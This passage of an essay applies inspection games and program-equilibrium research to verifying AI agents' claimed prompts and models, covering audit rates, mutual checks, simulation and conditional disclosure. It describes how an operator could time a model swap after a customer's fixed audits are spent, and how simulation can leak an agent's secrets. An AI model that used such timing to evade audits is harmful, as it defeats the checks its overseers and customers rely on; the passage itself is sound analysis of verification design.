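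Kovařík and colleagues assume that a check never errs. Cheating stops being profitable for Bobble only if Alice catches it with probability at least 5/6, so an imperfect check that detects less than 83% of cheating won't deter Bobble even if she uses it every time. If the check detects only 30%, Bobble would still keep $150,000 in 70% of attempts, an average of $105,000 per attempt.

Economists and mathematicians have studied this conflict as the inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to deter someone who gains by breaking a rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyzes a version where the inspector may miss a violation and a caught violator pays a fine. This version's only equilibrium is again mixed, with some violations and some inspections. A fine lets weaker or rarer checks deter violations, but only if the inspector can collect the fine. An operator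 who can reopen under a new name the next day has little to fear from being caught, which is one reason to prefer checks before the deal.

The inspector does better by committing to a checking rate in advance. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit induces the other side to behave legally as long as inspections remain. If Alice could bind herself to checking slightly more than 5/6 of the time, Bobble would always cooperate and her average gain would rise to about $19,170. She would have to convince Bobble that she will keep paying for checks that never find anything. She could publish the code that decides when to check, but then Bobble would need to verify her code.

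The clause "as long as inspections remain" matters for audits with a fixed budget. In the classic version of the game, the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. An operator who knows that a customer pays for four audits a month can wait until the fourth and then swap the model. If the customer instead chooses at random each day whether to audit, with no monthly limit, the operator can't know that the month's audits are over.

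### Checks in both directions

Alice's problem is one-sided because Bobble does not have to trust her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side can exploit the other, so the agent also needs evidence about the verifier. If the agent cannot tell a cooperator from a defector, it treats them alike, and a equals b. The verifier then earns more by defecting, however certain it is that the claimed system prompt and model version are running.

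The quality of the agent's own check therefore affects the verifier's calculation through a and b. Suppose the agent cooperates 95% of the time with a party that passes its check and 5% of the time with one that fails, and genuine cooperators pass 95% of the time. If the check also catches 95% of defectors, a is about 0.9 and b about 0.1, as in the earlier example. If it catches only 70%, b rises to 0.32 and the verifier needs a p of about 0.70. If it catches fewer than about 58%, no p is high enough. An operator who wants others to cooperate with its agent should therefore put effort into checking those others, as well as into making its own claims checkable.

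If two programs each decide what to do by running the other, neither ever finishes. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, build on Oesterheld's solution, a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. The chain of simulations then ends eventually, and two copies cooperate. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), such programs cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, even with two players. They can, however, sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

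A language agent would need many runs to estimate how often another model cooperates, because one run of a randomly sampling model shows only one possible choice. Kovařík and colleagues list fake code and code changed after sharing among the main limits of simulation. Attestation and proofs address those two problems.

### What a check gives away

The evidence that raises p often exposes things the operator has good reason to hide. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case where simulation harms both sides. Two partners could each earn 100 from a joint project, and the second would protect the profits with a password. If the first could easily simulate the second, it would learn the password and take the money. The second partner expects this and refuses the project, so both would prefer simulation to be impractical. An agent is in a similar position to the second partner if its full input contains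 account credentials or the highest price it will accept.

DiGiovanni and Clifton analyse a case in which the honest side declines to be inspected. Two countries dispute a territory, and the first does not know whether the second's army is strong. If the first thinks strength is unlikely, it makes an offer that a strong country would reject, and they go to war. Inspectors could verify the army's strength, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. A strong country therefore refuses inspection, and war follows even though it could have proved its strength.

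DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a device that reveals that side's private information only to a counterpart whose device is committed to revealing its own and playing the agreed action. The device discloses nothing to any other counterpart and takes the action that punishes the deviator most. They prove that with such devices any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each player's expected payoff is at least as high as the lowest the others could force on it. In the example, the strong country would show its army only to an opponent already bound not to attack the weak point.

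An operator could release its agent's complete prompt only to a counterpart whose attested code keeps the prompt confidential and does not use it to bargain harder. Neither of two secretive agents would have to disclose first, because each agent's device can read the other's conditions without seeing the information they protect. But the arrangement works only if each side can verify the other's code, and DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the code itself may contain the secrets.

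They suggest separating the strategy code from the code that holds private information, or placing copies of both agents in a secure box. Inside the box, the copies can read everything about each other but can report only their chosen actions and whatever they have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. A TEE running a published program could serve as the box if both operators accept the risk of physical attacks on the chip.

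Even a box that reports only "cooperate" or "defect" reveals some information each time it runs. If an agent has a secret maximum price between $0 and $10,000, a counterpart allowed to make ten offers in turn can find that maximum to within about $10. The published program should therefore fix how many times the copies may meet.
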